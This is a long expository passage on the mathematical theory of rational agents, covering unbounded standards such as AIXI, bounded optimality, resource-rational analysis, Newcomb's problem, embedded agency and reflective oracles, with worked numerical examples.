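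In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used Poe's mistake to defend theories that ignore the limits of computers. Someone who shared Poe's confusion wasn't ready to write a practical chess program, because they didn't know what kind of work the program had to do. Programmers knew this after Shannon's 1950 paper, but they still needed several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue's designers relied on the idea of a tree of moves that a program can search, even though the computer never searched every possible game. More generally, Soares argued that anyone who can't say how they would solve a problem on a computer the size of Jupiter probably isn't ready to design a practical approximation.

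The rule separates problems that need more computing power from problems that need better understanding. Suppose we want a program that makes as much diamond as possible. If an indestructible box displayed a score for us to maximize, we would know how to use unlimited computing power. We would run a bounded version of AIXI, which would never have to look inside the programs it uses as hypotheses because it needs only the scores they predict.

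However, no such box counts diamonds. To count them, the program would have to identify the carbon atoms in each hypothesis, and keep track of them after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. According to MIRI, nobody in 2015 knew how to write such a program for a computer of any size. The optimal standard lacked a value function, which a faster computer would not have supplied.

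Yudkowsky makes a similar point about chess in *unbounded analysis*. A philosopher could fill a paper with formulas about the "ideal goodness" of a move without ever stating what determines it. A programmer who tried to implement the theory would notice the gap on reaching the part that computes goodness. Asking for a program that would work on an impossibly large computer exposes the same gap much sooner, since nobody has to write the code that draws the board. (This test is stricter than Wyeth's definition, which also admits standards that no program computes.)

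Yudkowsky also warns that nobody can run a program written for an impossible computer, so some mistakes will go unnoticed. How much this matters is part of a wider dispute about the mathematical theory of agents. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) compares that theory with the theory of computation, which he thinks people in Babbage's day could have worked out without building a computer. He sees no use for experiments in his own work at present. One commenter replied that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, and that only experiments can show whether a theory of agents applies to anything. Another doubted Altair's suggestion that Turing developed his theory to build better computers, since Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure logic.

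Chess is an unusually favourable case for MIRI's side because its rules define the problem completely. Nobody had to check whether Shannon's tree of moves described real chess. For agents in general, theorists have to propose definitions of environment and value, and they can end up solving the wrong problem if those definitions are wrong.

### When the limits are the subject

With unlimited computing power, one can sort a list by trying every possible order until one is right. But 20 names have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders, so a computer that checked a billion a second could take 77 years. Merge sort needs at most 69 comparisons. A sorted list is easy to specify, and nearly everything computer scientists have learnt about sorting concerns how to produce one quickly.

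Intelligence may be more like sorting than like chess before Shannon. According to Wyeth, Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of agents, thinks intelligence is inherently about solving problems with limited computing resources. If he is right, a theory that assumes unlimited resources leaves out most of the subject.

Some questions arise only for agents with computational limits. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz discusses the psychologist Dedre Gentner's research on how people invent new theories. Gentner argues that people map the structure of something familiar onto something they don't understand, as Kepler did when he compared the power that moves the planets with light. An agent that can consider every hypothesis, such as AIXI, never has to decide which ones are worth constructing, so AIXI's definition doesn't help us judge when an analogy is good.

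Removing limits can also change which behaviour is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two unlimited players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, they defect in the last round because nothing comes after it. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players with limited memory. If each player is a machine with fewer internal states than some exponential function of the number of rounds, the game has an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate, so a theory of limited players has to do more than add errors to a theory of unlimited ones.

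Yudkowsky recognises that unlimited computing power can remove the difficulty a theorist wanted to understand. His example is an agent that designs its own successor. If the agent could simulate the successor exactly, it could check every decision in advance, but it would have to be larger than the successor, so each generation would be smaller than the last. The difficulty is how to trust a successor whose decisions the agent can't predict in detail. Yudkowsky's remedy is to add that difficulty to the problem as an explicit requirement and look again for a solution with unlimited computing power. This is a good answer when theorists can name the limit that matters, but it helps less if intelligence consists of thousands of separate ways to save computation.

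A limited agent also can't fully check whether it is spending its time well. One writer on LessWrong described an agent that improves its way of making decisions, then its way of choosing improvements, then its way of choosing those, until a fast and stupid predator eats it. Wherever the agent stops, it hasn't checked its highest-level procedure. It can't check everything afterwards either. If it makes a decision every second and a proper check takes ten seconds, an hour of decisions takes ten hours to check. On this view, an agent needs principles it can apply as fast as it acts, and a theory that is impossibly slow to apply can't be said to work.

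This is a serious difficulty for an agent that tries to justify itself, but less so for someone who judges the agent from outside. An hour spent looking for a faster method was worthwhile if it later saved more than an hour, even if the agent couldn't have known this in advance. An observer can score every way of dividing time between thinking and acting, including the one that ended with a predator eating the agent.

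### Whether an agent ought to do what it can't

Many philosophers accept a principle, which they usually trace to Immanuel Kant, that "ought" implies "can": nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If the principle covers rational choice, a limited chess player has no obligation to play perfectly. Russell and Subramanian object to perfect rationality on similar grounds, calling its requirements "fundamentally unsatisfiable". An essay on the website Edge adds that deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car isn't much use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

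But "can" is ambiguous. Saying that an agent can do the best thing may mean only that the action is available to it, or also that it has a reliable way to find that action. Suppose a safe has a six-digit code and allows one attempt. A visitor can enter any of the million codes, including the right one, but has no reliable way to open the safe. A chess player can move the right piece to the right square, but may have no way to find that move in time.

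The standards in earlier sections require the player to find the right move, because it follows from the rules and the position, but they don't require the visitor to enter the right code, because nothing in the visitor's history reveals it. A limited agent could reasonably object that lacking the result of a calculation is much like lacking a fact, since either can leave it unable to tell which action is best.

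Critics of act-utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences, had raised the related objection that nobody can work out all the consequences of an act before doing it. In 1971 the philosopher Eugene Bales replied that a theory can be an account of what makes acts right without being a procedure for making decisions. Similarly, the most profitable investment is the one that will earn the most, but an investor can't use that definition to choose one.

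Under Bales's distinction, an optimal standard can still measure behaviour, but a limited agent also needs to know what to do. Suppose a chess player can either take a certain draw, worth ½, or try for a forced win that requires finding ten difficult moves in a row, where a single mistake loses the game. A perfect player should go for the win. A player who finds each difficult move with probability 0.9 would win only about 35% of the time, and so should take the draw.

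Both recommendations come from the same value function, which gives a value to every policy and so also ranks the policies a limited agent can follow. For such an agent, this ranking is usually more helpful than a description of the best policy overall.

### Imitating the ideal

An agent that can't match an ideal can do worse by getting as close to it as possible. In the earlier example with actions L and R, the best policy was to choose R, see which world had come about, and then claim in G or retreat in B, for a value of 0.72. An agent whose machinery makes it retreat every time would get 0.3 if it copied the ideal first move, R, but 0.6 if it chose L.

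Counting the choices a policy shares with the best policy is the wrong way to rank policies here. A complete policy specifies a first action, an action in G and an action in B. "R, then always retreat" matches the best policy on two of the three. "L, and retreat in either world" matches it on only one but is worth twice as much.

An agent should choose R if it is likely enough to follow through. Let $q$ be the probability that it acts correctly after R, and suppose that otherwise it retreats regardless of the state of the world. R is then worth $0.3 + 0.42q$, which is more than 0.6 only if $q$ is above about 0.71. An agent that gets better at the second step but stays below that threshold still shouldn't copy the ideal first step.

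Economists know this problem from the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. They showed that if an economy can't meet one condition for an optimum, it may do better by departing from the other conditions as well. For example, breaking up a monopoly normally benefits consumers, because competing firms usually produce more. But if production pollutes a river and nobody can control the pollution, the extra output may do more harm than good.

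In a 1986 example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but if he accepts the invitation, he will never write the review. Some philosophers think he ought to accept, because he could accept and then write it. Others think he ought to decline, given what he would actually do. The agent that always retreats is an easier case. By assumption it can't claim, so both groups should tell it to choose L.

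In other cases, getting closer to an ideal does help. The philosopher Julia Staffel argued in a 2020 book that people whose degrees of belief can't be perfectly coherent still benefit from making them less incoherent, as long as they do it in the right way. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6. Whether or not it rains, the squared errors of these two numbers add up to 0.52, and lowering both numbers to 0.55 reduces the total to 0.505. The change also reduces losses from betting. Someone who pays 0.60 for each of two tickets, one worth 1 if it rains and the other worth 1 if it doesn't, is certain to lose 0.20. At 0.55 each, the certain loss is 0.10.

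Even here, the direction of the change matters. Changing the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.25 would also bring their sum closer to 1, but the error would rise to 1.37 if the day stayed dry. Moving straight toward the nearest coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, reduces the squared error whether or not it rains. Moving a policy closer to the optimal one does not guarantee a similar improvement, because the value of a first action can depend on what the agent will do next.

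It is sometimes unclear which of two agents is closer to the ideal, and Aronowitz points out that the answer may depend on the environment. If one chess player makes mistakes only in rook endings and another only in pawn endings, whichever player reaches their weak endings less often may come closer to perfect play. Comparing the value each agent achieves settles such cases, because that value depends on how often each situation arises and how much a mistake there lowers the value. For a limited agent, then, approaching an ideal should mean getting closer in value, even if its actions become less like the ideal ones.

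### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian turn this into an exact standard called bounded optimality. Let $M$ be a machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ the finite set of programs it can run. Running a program $l$ on $M$ produces an agent function, $\text{Agent}(l, M)$, which specifies what the agent does at every moment. The feasible agent functions are those that some program produces:

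$$\text{Feasible}(M) = \{\, \text{Agent}(l, M) : l \in \mathcal{L}_M \,\}$$

Feasibility is a stronger requirement than computability, because the program has to deliver each action on time. Let $\mathbf{E}$ be a set of environments with a probability for each, and $V(f, \mathbf{E})$ the average value of an agent function $f$ over them. A perfectly rational agent and a bounded-optimal program are then

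$$f_{\text{opt}} \in \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E}), \qquad l_{\text{opt}} \in \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(\text{Agent}(l, M), \mathbf{E})$$

The first maximum ranges over all agent functions, and the second only over those the machine can implement. Since $\mathcal{L}_M$ is finite, there is always at least one best program.

Suppose an agent answers a series of separate problems, and each second of delay lowers the value of an answer by 0.02. A thorough search finds an answer worth 1.0, the highest possible, in ten seconds. A simple rule gives an answer worth 0.9 on average in one second. With the penalty for delay, the search is worth $1.0 - 0.02 \times 10 = 0.80$ and the rule $0.9 - 0.02 \times 1 = 0.88$, so the agent should use the rule. Russell and Subramanian prove that when the penalty per second is fixed, and the agent's programs are sequences of such procedures, the best program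 is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its time.

Which program is better depends on the machine. On a machine twice as fast, the search takes five seconds and is worth 0.90, while the rule takes half a second and is worth 0.89. The search is now the better program, although the problems and the value of the answers are the same.

An agent that decides afresh each time whether to search can do worse than one that always uses the rule, because deciding takes time. The statistician I. J. Good had something like this case-by-case choice in mind in 1971 when he described "type II" rationality, which maximises expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of deliberation. Suppose half the problems are easy, so that the rule's answer is worth 1.0, and half are hard, so that it is worth 0.8. On the original machine, the rule is best for easy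 problems (0.98) and the search is slightly better for hard ones (0.80 against 0.78). Picking the right method every time would give an average of 0.89, compared with 0.88 for always using the rule. But if it takes a second to tell whether a problem is hard, the average falls to 0.87.

Russell and Subramanian make this objection to type II rationality in general. On their reading, this standard requires the best deliberation for each decision but ignores the work of finding that deliberation, which is often harder than the original problem. Bounded optimality avoids the difficulty by judging whole programs. The time a program spends deciding how to think or searching for improvements to itself counts against it like any other delay, so an outside observer doesn't need a separate standard for each level of the LessWrong writer's regress.

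The best program can be more complicated when the agent doesn't know how long it has. Russell and Subramanian's example is a machine that sorts letters and must send each one to a bin before the next arrives. If the deadline is known, then by their theorem the machine should use the best procedure that finishes in time. Suppose instead that the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds, and that the machine can then act on its best answer so far. A quick method takes two seconds and gives an answer worth 0.5, and a slow one takes four seconds and gives an answer worth 0.9. On average, the quick method alone is worth 0.40 and the slow one alone 0.54. Running the quick method first and then the slow one is worth 0.56 on average, because the machine is less likely to have no answer when the next letter arrives.

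Bounded optimality is itself an optimal standard, specified from outside the agent, but it compares only the policies that programs on the agent's machine can produce. It doesn't require anyone to be able to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. They don't identify the best one. Finding it may well be harder than finding the best move in one position, because the best program has to do well across all the games the computer might play.

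So bounded optimality satisfies "ought implies can" only in part. Some program meets the standard, but the engineer who has to choose one is like the visitor at the safe, able to type the right program but not to identify it. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program with this property does as well as the best one on sufficiently complex problems if its machine is faster by some constant factor. Computer scientists make a similar comparison between algorithms when they ignore constant factors in running time.

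The two standards are most informative together. In the first example, an agent that gave perfect answers without delay would score 1.0. The best program for the original machine scores 0.88, and an agent that always searches scores 0.80. The searching agent falls short of perfect by 0.20, of which 0.12 is due to the machine and 0.08 to the choice of program. The unlimited standard shows how much a better machine might gain, while the bounded one helps avoid blaming the agent's designers for the whole shortfall.

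### Using limits to explain behaviour

Psychologists use the same idea to explain what people do. Lewis and colleagues state each theory as an "optimal program problem". A researcher specifies a machine with certain limits, an environment to which it has adapted and a utility function, then works out which program would do best. The researcher does this optimising, and the theory doesn't require people to search through possible programs in their heads. If the predicted behaviour matches what people do, the match supports the hypothesis that they have those limits and have adapted to them.

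Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths call a closely related method "resource-rational analysis". They look for the mental procedure that gives the best results after a deduction for the time and effort it takes, as in the comparison of 0.80 with 0.88. The main difference from Russell and Subramanian's project is that a psychologist has to infer the machine from observed behaviour, whereas an engineer already knows the machine and wants a program for it.

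Older rational analyses had no general rule for what to do when people's behaviour didn't match the optimum. In a resource-rational analysis, a mismatch suggests where to look for a limit. This makes the method productive, but it also gives researchers one more thing to adjust until the behaviour looks optimal. They need independent evidence about memory, speed or noise in the senses for the same reason they need it about goals.

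Even a successful analysis can leave open what kind of limit the agent has. Aronowitz imagines a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. The diner then sees that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which they like less than Xi'an noodles, and switches to the Xi'an noodles. Shifts like this have appeared in many experiments, and they look irrational because an option the diner won't choose shouldn't affect the choice between the other two.

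In a model by Andrew Howes and colleagues, the diner has stable preferences but can consult them only through noisy impressions. If the diner finds the Xi'an noodles clearly better than something similar, that is a hint that they are good, so it makes sense to use the comparison. Aronowitz builds a rival model from a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Icard. The mathematics is the same, but the diner has no stable preferences behind the impressions. The preferences are dispositions to have one impression or another, and they shift. No observation of behaviour could distinguish the two models, so even a perfect match between the diner's choices and a bounded standard wouldn't show which kind of mind produced them.

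### Three tests of a useful theory

Wyeth has proposed three tests for whether a theory of intelligence is likely to be useful, regardless of its elegance. He starts by observing that Markov decision processes, in which the agent always sees the state it is in, are much less general than AIXI but have probably been far more useful in practice. Their simplifying assumptions hold exactly for many games and allowed researchers to invent efficient algorithms.

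The first test is whether a theory's results depend on arbitrary choices in its definitions. Turing's theory of computation does extremely well, because the same functions remain computable if one changes the number of symbols a Turing machine uses or lets its tape run in both directions. A robust theory should also give only slightly wrong results when its assumptions are roughly true.

The second test is whether an agent can learn from experience whatever the theory leaves unspecified. Bayesian prediction usually passes, because people who start from different priors tend to agree once they have seen enough of the same data. Wyeth calls this self-optimisation. He accepts that AIXI does less well than Solomonoff's predictor on both tests, since a bad choice of universal computer can ruin AIXI's behaviour. But he suspects that a long enough record of past interaction would solve the problem.

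The third test is whether the theory has a version that changes smoothly, so that engineers can improve a system through many small adjustments. Changing one character of an ordinary program often breaks it, while slightly changing one connection in a neural network usually has a slight effect. Wyeth points out that nearly all modern machine learning relies on such adjustments. He says he doesn't know exactly why smooth methods succeed where searches over separate alternatives fail, and he considers this test more open to dispute than the other two.

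Bounded optimality does badly on the first test. Wyeth objects that the best program for one computer may not run on another. Doubling the machine's speed also reversed the ranking of the search and the rule. This is hardly a fault for an engineer with one particular machine, who wants an answer that depends on it. But it limits how much anyone can learn about intelligence in general from the best program for a single computer.

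Perfect play in chess fails the third test as it stands, because it gives a programmer nothing to adjust in small steps. Shannon's rough formula for scoring positions does better, since a programmer can raise the value of a bishop from 3 to 3.1, play a few thousand games and see whether the program wins more often.

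## Agents that are part of the environment

The standards described so far assume that an agent is separate from its environment. They give the probability of the next percept as $\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$, which depends on the agent's actions but on nothing else about the agent. The environment can't respond to how the agent thinks, and nothing that happens can change the rule the agent uses to choose actions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen and affects the game only through the controller.

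A real agent is a physical part of its environment. It is smaller than the world it reasons about and made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so other things in that world can copy, inspect or break it. It can also study and change itself. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents embedded.

### Actions, policies and agents

In *action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Wyeth distinguishes three things that someone might use a theory of rationality to choose.

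An action theory is about choosing the best action, and it treats the decision maker as separate from the rest of the universe. Wyeth considers AIXI arguably the general solution to this problem. A policy theory is about choosing the best policy when the environment may respond to the policy itself. For example, a spouse may notice that someone is disposed to lie before that person has lied. An agent theory is about choosing the best physical thing to build. Wyeth counts bounded optimality as an agent theory, although it still separates the machine from its surroundings. He knows of no general solution for policies or agents.

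The best policy may differ from the best actions, and the best thing to build may be something that makes no choices, such as a boat if a flood is coming, as Wyeth notes. An agent theory may also be of little use to people who already exist, since it could recommend rewiring their entire brains.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem that distinguishes choosing an action from choosing a policy, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds \$1,000, and an opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor studied the player and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is correct for 99% of players who take one box and 99% of players who take both.

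People who take one box receive $0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = \$990{,}000$ on average. People who take both receive $0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = \$11{,}000$. The table separates the effect of the prediction from the effect of the choice.

| What the predictor studied | Chance of the million | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player disposed to take one box | 0.99 | \$990,000 | \$991,000 |
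| A player disposed to take both | 0.01 | \$10,000 | \$11,000 |

Someone choosing a policy in advance also chooses the row, so they are comparing \$990,000 with \$11,000, and the best policy is to take one box. Someone choosing an action after the predictor has left can only choose within a row, and taking both boxes is worth \$1,000 more in either row. When the environment responds only to actions, choosing the best action at every history always produces the best policy. The proof assumes that the probabilities of percepts stay the same when the agent changes its policy, but in this problem they change.

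Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because it judges an action by its effects and the player can no longer change what is in the opaque box. A friend who could see inside would always advise taking both. The theory's defenders accept that one-boxers leave richer, but say that the predictor has chosen to reward people for being irrational. They can also agree that anyone who hears about the game before the prediction is made should try to become a one-boxer.

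Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. It judges an action by how well things will probably go given that the agent takes it, and taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there. With these prizes, the recommendation holds as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The usual objection is that an action can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. Suppose a gene causes both a disease and a liking for chess, and chess itself is harmless. Refusing to play would be evidence of not having the gene, but it would not prevent the disease. Defenders reply that people who already feel the liking know what it indicates, so playing gives them no further evidence that they have the gene.

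Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, treats a choice as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place. If the predictor worked out what the player's procedure would do, the procedure's output determines both the prediction and the choice, so the player should take one box. The gene doesn't run the procedure, so the theory doesn't rule out playing chess. But it is hard to decide when two physical processes run the same procedure. A predictor might achieve 99% accuracy by simulating players or by finding that nearly everyone over 40 takes one box. In the second case, a 50-year-old who switched to taking both boxes would still find the million, because the prediction was based on age.

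Wyeth would take one box for another reason. If the predictor works by simulation, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that he is the simulated player. Suppose the simulation is perfect and he wants the real player to get the money. If he is in the simulation, taking one box puts \$1,000,000 in the real player's box. If he isn't, taking one box loses him \$1,000. The average gain is $0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = \$499{,}500$, so even a causal decision theorist should take one box. If he knew he wasn't in a simulation, he would take both. He says the argument fails if the predictor reads neurons directly, but that someone designing an agent for a world full of such predictors should still design it to take one box.

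### Keeping a secret

A card game from Demski and Garrabrant produces a similar conflict with an opponent who is merely good at reasoning. Alice receives a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Bob's payoff rewards him for stating his true belief.

If Alice sees a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose \$1 whenever it is. That policy loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob learns nothing and states ½, so she loses 25 cents every time. The better policy requires her to keep a low card hidden even though showing it would save her 25 cents.

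Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends whatever the agent would have committed to before learning anything, so Alice should hide her card. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this makes sense only if the agent could foresee every situation at the start, which an agent smaller than its world can't do. The theories disagree about a single round that nobody will remember. If Alice expected to play many more rounds, ordinary planning would also give her a reason to hide her card, since showing it now could change what Bob infers later.

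### The best bits to put into the universe

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed several ways of making an agent part of its environment. In the most extreme, the universe is a computation and the agent is only a collection of bits on its tape. A designer can choose those bits only once, at the start. The universe's rules then apply to them, and may run them as a program, change them or erase them.

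One way to write the resulting standard is

$$b^* \in \arg\max_{b \in \{0,1\}^l} \; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, U_\nu(b)$$

Here $b$ is a string of $l$ bits, $\nu$ is a possible universe with prior weight $w(\nu)$, and $U_\nu(b)$ is the expected total utility in that universe if it starts with $b$ in the agent's place. The formula has no actions, percepts or policy. If some universes contain predictors that inspect the agent's bits, or anvils that fall on them, the sum includes the effects on expected utility.

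Wyeth and Hutter (2025) object in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the formulation assumes too little. It seems to cover every problem of embedded agents, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. Different universes would treat the same bits differently, so the best string depends heavily on which universes get the most weight, and nothing guarantees that this string learns or plans. Wyeth adds that the formulation doesn't seem to have led to any algorithms for approximating it.

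Demski and Garrabrant raise a different objection, which is that the formulation evaluates an agent from the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer outside the universe, and an embedded agent can't step outside to work out how it should think. This is a fair objection if one wants a theory of how such an agent should reason. It has less force against an optimal standard, which always takes the outside view. As a standard, the formulation is definite, but it gives too little detail to distinguish a good agent from an object that does well because of where it happens to be.

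### Knowing one's own choice

An agent inside the world can also have trouble comparing its options, even in a trivial problem. Suppose it can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and cares only about money. If it knows its own program, it may be able to deduce that it will take the \$10. It then assigns probability zero to taking the \$5, so its expected payoff given that it takes the \$5 is $0/0$, which is undefined.

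Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that uses proofs instead. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$", with $x$ greater than $y$. It takes the \$5 if it finds one and the \$10 otherwise. Given enough time to search, it always takes the \$5, although one would expect it to take the \$10.

Let $S$ be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". Suppose $S$ has a proof. The program will find it and take the \$5, which makes the first half of $S$ true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the \$10, and in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So if $S$ is provable, $S$ is true, and the program's axioms are strong enough to prove this. The logician Martin Löb proved that when a system can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true", it can also prove $S$.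 So $S$ has a proof, and the program finds it and takes the \$5.

A programmer might make the agent sometimes choose at random, so that it learns what each option yields. This works for the two bills but not in every case. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can tell what kind of person the applicant is. A single random theft may go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, but someone disposed to steal wouldn't get the job. Random acts can therefore mislead the agent about the results of a policy.

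An outside judge can easily score the program, giving it 5 points out of a possible 10. The difficulty arises when we want the agent to reach the right answer by reasoning about itself as part of the world.

### Worlds that contain AIXI

The puzzle of the two bills doesn't arise for AIXI, because its hypotheses treat its actions as inputs from outside the environment. But AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI or a physical copy of the first. Its guarantees therefore don't cover such a world.

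Adding more powerful environments to the class doesn't help by itself, because the best policy for the larger class is usually too hard to compute to belong to that class either. Two agents also can't simply run each other's programs, because the first would simulate the second simulating the first, without end.

Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, a name that comes from 1993 work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. The problem is to find a class of strategies in which each player can give some weight to what the others will actually do, and in which the best response to such beliefs is also in the class. One small class works for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in it cooperates until a chosen round or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who expects the opponent to start defecting in round 50 does best by starting in round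 49, and that strategy is also in the class. For larger classes, theorists mostly proved impossibility results.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way for agents to reason about others of their own kind. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves use the oracle. A question consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with a probability above $p$. If $T$ always produces an output of 0 or 1, the answer is

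- "yes" if the probability is above $p$,
- "no" if it is below $p$,
- "yes" or "no" at random, with any odds, if it is exactly $p$.

The last rule removes the usual contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would never output 1, and if it always answered "no", the program would always output 1, so both answers would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers "yes" 70% of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3, and the rules then allow a random answer.

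If $T$ may run forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one output or the other and answers as if $T$ had the resulting probabilities. It therefore doesn't solve the halting problem, since a definite answer about $T$ doesn't show whether $T$ ever stops. A player with the oracle could still play perfectly on the slot machine whose better button depends on what program $n$ outputs. The player asks whether program $n$ outputs 1 with probability above ½, then presses B if the answer is "yes" and A if it is "no". If the program outputs neither 0 nor 1, the answer may be arbitrary, but then the buttons are equally good.

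A program can also use the oracle to estimate a probability by asking about ½, then about ¼ or ¾, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to an interval of about 0.001. An agent can estimate the value of each action this way and use the oracle to determine which value is higher, even in a world with other agents that do the same. The theory doesn't need to treat agents specially, since they are programs with access to the oracle, like everything else in the environment. When two agents play matching pennies, where one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, both can choose heads with probability ½.

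The original proof showed that such an oracle exists but gave no way to approximate one, and the oracle could have been above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approach the behaviour of agents that use them. Wyeth and Hutter consider the version of AIXI built on such an oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agents. This version belongs to the same class as the environments it considers, and it can be approximated increasingly well given more computing time.

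Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that such agents can learn to respond almost optimally to one another in every computable game with any number of players, even if they start out unaware that other players exist. For any margin ε, the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of the best response to the others approaches 1. The agents' strategies are limit computable. They are based on Thompson sampling because a Bayes-optimal player may stop exploring too soon.

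A 2001 argument by Dean Foster and Peyton Young seems to rule this out. They argued that a rational player of matching pennies randomises only when heads and tails have exactly equal value. Tiny random changes to the payoffs almost always break that equality, so the players stop randomising and become predictable. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class excludes arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle's treatment of programs that never stop can make two values exactly equal. With this reply the theorem stands, but it depends heavily on the fine details of the oracle.

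All the players must also use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues call hard to justify for people. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The agents still have unlimited computing power, so this approach removes the self-reference problem but does not make the agent smaller than its world.

### Joint AIXI

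A simpler idea is to stop treating actions as inputs. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program had produced both. Each hypothesis $\nu$ then predicts the agent's actions too, and an action changes its weight:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t} a_t) = w(\nu)\, \frac{\nu(h_{<t} a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t} a_t)}$$

Here $\xi_U$ is the mixture over such sequences. In ordinary AIXI, the agent's actions never change the weights on its hypotheses. Suppose joint AIXI has two equally weighted hypotheses, and it presses button A with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. When it considers pressing A, the weight on the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Joint AIXI therefore reasons roughly like an evidential decision theorist.

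People had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails. Wyeth and Hutter tested it on a very simple environment, in which each percept is a copy of the action the agent has just taken. Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than its hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter had no guarantee about what the actions would be and considered the worst possible sequence.

For some sequences of actions, the mixture never learns the rule. Its probability for the correct next percept falls below some fixed level under 1 infinitely often, so the probability it assigns to the whole series of percepts goes to zero. This can't happen with ordinary AIXI's mixture, which always assigns that series at least the prior weight of the copying environment. The bad sequences aren't computable, but a person would still spot the copying at once.

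The failure disappears after normalisation, which rescales the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised mixture learns to predict any deterministic environment in the class, as long as percepts keep coming, whatever the agent does. This result covers the copying environment with the bad sequences, so the original mixture can't have assigned its missing probability to wrong percepts there. It must have assigned it to the possibility that no further symbol would come.

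These results leave the main question open. Nobody has shown that joint AIXI would ever choose the bad sequences itself, so it might learn perfectly well from its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter also don't know whether normalisation helps when the environment is random, though they think it unlikely. They have no result on the speed of learning comparable to the one for AIXI.

### Agents that predict themselves

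Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. It keeps separate predictions for the environment, $\xi$, and for its own future actions, $\zeta$, and chooses

$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) \in \arg\max_{a_t} V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t} a_t)$$

Self-AIXI optimises only its next action. For later actions, it replaces the maxima of expectimax with an average over what it predicts it will do. Wyeth and colleagues think this arguably describes human planning, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

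On the two-lever machine with two pulls left and even odds, let $q$ be the probability Self-AIXI assigns to choosing the better lever on the last pull. Starting with lever 1 is then worth $1.1 + 0.1q$, and starting with lever 2 is worth $0.8 + 0.5q$. Self-AIXI tries lever 2 only if $q$ is above 0.75, because what it would learn is worth little if it doesn't expect to use it. But Self-AIXI does choose the better lever on the last pull. If it plays many such games, it will see this in its own record, $q$ will rise, and it will begin to explore.

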